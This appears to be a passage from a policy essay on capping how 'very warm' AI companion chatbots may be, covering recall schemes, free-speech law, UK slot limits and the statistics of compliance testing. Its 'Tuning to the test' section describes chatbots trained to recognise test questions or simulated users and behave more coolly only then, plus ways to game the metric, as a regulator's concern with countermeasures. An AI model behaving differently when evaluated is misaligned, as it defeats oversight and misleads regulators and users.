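| European Parliament resolution | Ages 13 and 16 | Access |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on the intensity of human-like behaviour. Their time thresholds don't cap an adult's use, and they are high compared with the amounts of use that researchers have tested. The heaviest user in the month-long OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so no participant's average daily use would have triggered a two-hour reminder. Fraser and colleagues also doubt that disclosure helps people who are already attached very much, because users can know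 that a chatbot isn't human and still have strong feelings about it.

### Approval, recall and the case against bans

Bernstein wants companion bots to be proven safe before launch, as new drugs are, and wants an agency with the power to recall bots already on sale. She argues that bills widely described as bans for minors are in fact recalls, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. Carmakers already handle recalls of connected cars this way, by sending a software fix to every vehicle.

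She argues that chatbots need continued monitoring because one approved as safe may become unsafe as it learns from new data or as the company's business model shifts. She also thinks that a firm that makes its bot less engaging loses users to rivals, so only a rule that binds every firm would let them make their bots safer without that loss. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, which she attributes to the threat of compulsory ones.

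The proposal leaves open what a redesigned bot would have to achieve before it could return. A numerical limit would help, because a company can test whether its product is below 5% but has to guess when it has done enough to stop "fostering dependence". In China, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) also calls for risk testing before launch.

The technology think tank ITIF opposes banning AI companions for children. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* argues that bans would deprive young people of round-the-clock advice and support, and that companies would have to check every adult's age to keep children out. It also warns that loose definitions of AI companions would cover ChatGPT and even Siri. ITIF prefers parental controls and customisation.

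The point about definitions is good against bans but weaker against limits. A ban needs a boundary between companions and other chatbots, whereas a limit on very warm messages could apply to all chatbots, and a tool that rarely sends such messages would easily comply. A limit would also leave teenagers with a chatbot to talk to, though age checks would still be needed if minors had a stricter limit. Bernstein replies that minors routinely get round parental controls.

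Companies may also withdraw a feature that they could have toned down. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported on the day the measures took effect that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three major Chinese AI platforms, had recently announced that they were suspending their AI agent features. Xinhua didn't give their reasons. A clear numerical limit might make companies less inclined to withdraw a feature, because they would know how much of it they could keep.

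### Is warmth speech?

In the United States, a limit on what a chatbot writes could conflict with the First Amendment. Bernstein thinks rules on companion bots would survive a challenge, and cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after a long relationship with a Character.AI bot. In May 2025, the federal judge declined to hold at that early stage that the bot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court considered the question.

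Her other example is *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for addicting a minor. According to Bernstein, the verdict rested on defective design rather than speech. She argues that human-like features are also functional design, which courts would review under a fairly lenient standard.

That argument works better for autoplay or late-night notifications, which a regulator can restrict without reading anything, than for warmth. To enforce a limit on warmth, somebody has to read each message and decide what it expresses, because "I'm sorry" differs from "My heart sank when I read that" only in its words. A court could well see this as regulating content, which would be much harder to justify. JCOTS considers the question open, and notes that the First Amendment protects the right to listen as well as the right to speak.

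Evidence of harm could matter a great deal in such a case. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Among other objections, the Court said that the state's studies showed correlation rather than causation and found only small effects. A randomised trial with a dose-response curve for lasting loneliness would overcome much of that objection, but a six-point rise in sadness at the end of a chatbot trial might not.

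### Britain's limits on online slots

Britain already limits the intensity of a digital product that some people find hard to stop using. A rule in force since October 2021 requires each spin of an online slot game to last at least 2.5 seconds. Limits introduced in spring 2025 cap stakes at £5 a spin for players aged 25 and over and £2 for players aged 18 to 24.

These are limits on graded features. The stake limit varies by age, but no game can accept a stake of £5.01. Regulators could set these limits without deciding whether slots are "addictive", just as they could set a warmth limit without deciding whether a chatbot is "human-like".

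The British rules don't limit how long someone can play, so they don't limit total exposure. At 24 spins a minute, a player of 40 can stake £120 a minute, or £7,200 an hour, and a player of 20 can stake £2,880 an hour. The rules work like a limit on the concentration of a chemical in water that is set without any assumption about how much people drink.

The government also didn't calculate the £5 or £2 limit from a dose-response curve. It consulted on adult limits from £2 to £15 and chose £5, which matched the limit on casino machines. It justified the lower limit for young adults partly by their higher rates of gambling harm. So the slots rules are a precedent for limiting intensity by law, but not for deriving the limit as toxicologists do. They are also much easier to apply than limits on human-like behaviour would be, because money and time can be measured without a judge model.

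### Testing a chatbot against a 5% limit

Suppose the law allows at most 5% of messages to be very warm. An inspector runs a test the size of AnthroBench, with 960 conversations of five chatbot messages each, and finds 216 very warm messages out of 4,800. That is 4.5%, so the chatbot seems to comply.

But another 4,800 messages would give a slightly different figure. If the company has to show that it complies, the inspector should ask how high the true share could plausibly be. A common approximation for the 95% upper bound is

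upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share and n is the number of independent results. The outcome depends on what counts as independent.

| What counts as independent | n | Upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message | 4,800 | 4.99% | Pass |
| Each conversation | 960 | 5.6% | Fail |
| Each of the 120 original questions | 120 | 7.6% | Fail |

Messages in the same conversation tend to be alike, since a chatbot that says it missed the user in its second message may well say so again in its fourth. If the five messages were always all very warm or all not, the inspector would really have only 960 results. The truth is probably in between. When ρ is the correlation between messages in the same conversation, the effective number is

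n = 4,800 / (1 + 4ρ)

With a ρ of 0.2, the upper bound is 5.2% and the chatbot fails. It passes only if ρ is below about 0.008, meaning the messages are practically independent. The last row of the table applies if all eight versions of each opening question produce the same behaviour. This is unlikely, but it shows why many different questions are better than many versions of a few.

The outcome also depends on who bears the burden of proof. With 960 independent results, a company that must prove compliance needs an observed share just below 4%, while a regulator that must prove a violation needs an observed share of about 6.3%. European inspectors of pesticide residues give the seller the benefit of the doubt. They normally assume a measurement error of 50%, so they act only when the measured residue is more than twice the limit. Bernstein's approval scheme would put the burden on the company.

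If companies have to prove compliance, they will need to aim well below the legal limit. With 960 independent results, a chatbot whose true share is 4% would fail about half the time. To pass 19 times out of 20, it would need a true share of about 3%. A larger test would reduce this margin. A chatbot with an observed share of 4.5% would pass if the test included about 4,650 independent conversations. A large company could run this test at modest expense, since software can run and score the conversations.

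### After an update

A pass applies only to the version tested. A company can change a chatbot's manner by retraining it or just by rewriting the instructions it receives before each conversation. Fraser and colleagues describe how OpenAI made ChatGPT less human-like after its GPT-4o model, then partly reversed the change after users protested. Both changes could have happened between yearly inspections.

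China requires a new safety assessment when new technology changes a service significantly, but a one-line change to a chatbot's instructions might not qualify. Requiring the automatic test for every release would be safer, but it would also give companies many chances to pass by luck. A chatbot exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each time, so a company that tried ten slightly different versions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Companies should therefore have to register every test in advance and report the failures.

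Enforcement can itself hurt people. When Replika and OpenAI made their chatbots less intimate, some users felt distress and loss. A software recall is easy because the fix can be made remotely, but that fix could also change the behaviour of a million companion chatbots overnight. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with notice. A regulator could lower the limit in steps over a year, for example from 20% to 10% and then to 5%.

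### When users choose the warmth

Many products let users decide how friendly the chatbot is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said ChatGPT should act like a friend "only if you want it". JCOTS suggests a default version with limited sycophancy and no human-like cues such as personal pronouns. Users could loosen these limits through an account. Such settings respect adults' choices, but the people who choose the warmest one may be those most at risk.

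An average across settings would hide the very warm ones. If 90% of users have a plain version in which 1% of messages are very warm, and 10% choose a version in which 30% are, the average is 3.9% and the product passes. Inspectors would have to test each setting separately and include simulated users who ask for affection, since Kirk and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots became much warmer when users requested it.

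The law could reasonably apply the limit to every setting available to minors but only to the default setting for adults. Adults could then choose settings that exceed the limit, and the guidance value would no longer protect those who did.

Some users also run open models on their own computers, where no company controls the setting. Australia's code partly addresses this by covering platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, which must require their customers to comply, but it can't stop someone from steering a downloaded model at home.

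### Tuning to the test

Companies could lower their scores without reducing harm. If the test questions are public, a company could train its chatbot to respond coolly to them, or whenever it recognises a simulated user. Volkswagen similarly used software that detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust pollution only while they lasted. Regulators can keep the questions secret and replace them often. They can also score a sample of real conversations donated by users and compare the result with the test score. A large gap would suggest that the company had trained the chatbot to behave differently during tests.

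The definition of the limit creates other loopholes. A company could keep almost every message slightly less warm than the reference reply, so that the user receives constant affection but no message counts towards the limit. It could also lower the share of very warm messages by sending more messages overall. Suppose 6 of every 100 messages are very warm, which exceeds the 5% limit. If the company splits each of the other 94 into two, the share falls to 6 in 194, or 3.1%, while the user still receives six very warm messages. Counting very warm messages per conversation or per thousand words would close that loophole, and a second limit based on a milder reference reply would address messages kept just below the first.

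Companies can comply with time-based rules in ways that defeat their purpose. Zhang mentions that a company might design its product to deliberately interrupt deep conversations, which could make a chatbot worse to talk to without making anyone less dependent on it. A badly placed cap on warmth would also let a company choose the level of warmth at which attachment peaked in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

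A regulator can hold a company to a specified score on a specified test if the regulator controls the questions, the judge model and the number of attempts. It has much less control over how many very warm messages a particular user receives, because that also depends on the settings the user picks, what they write and how long they stay.
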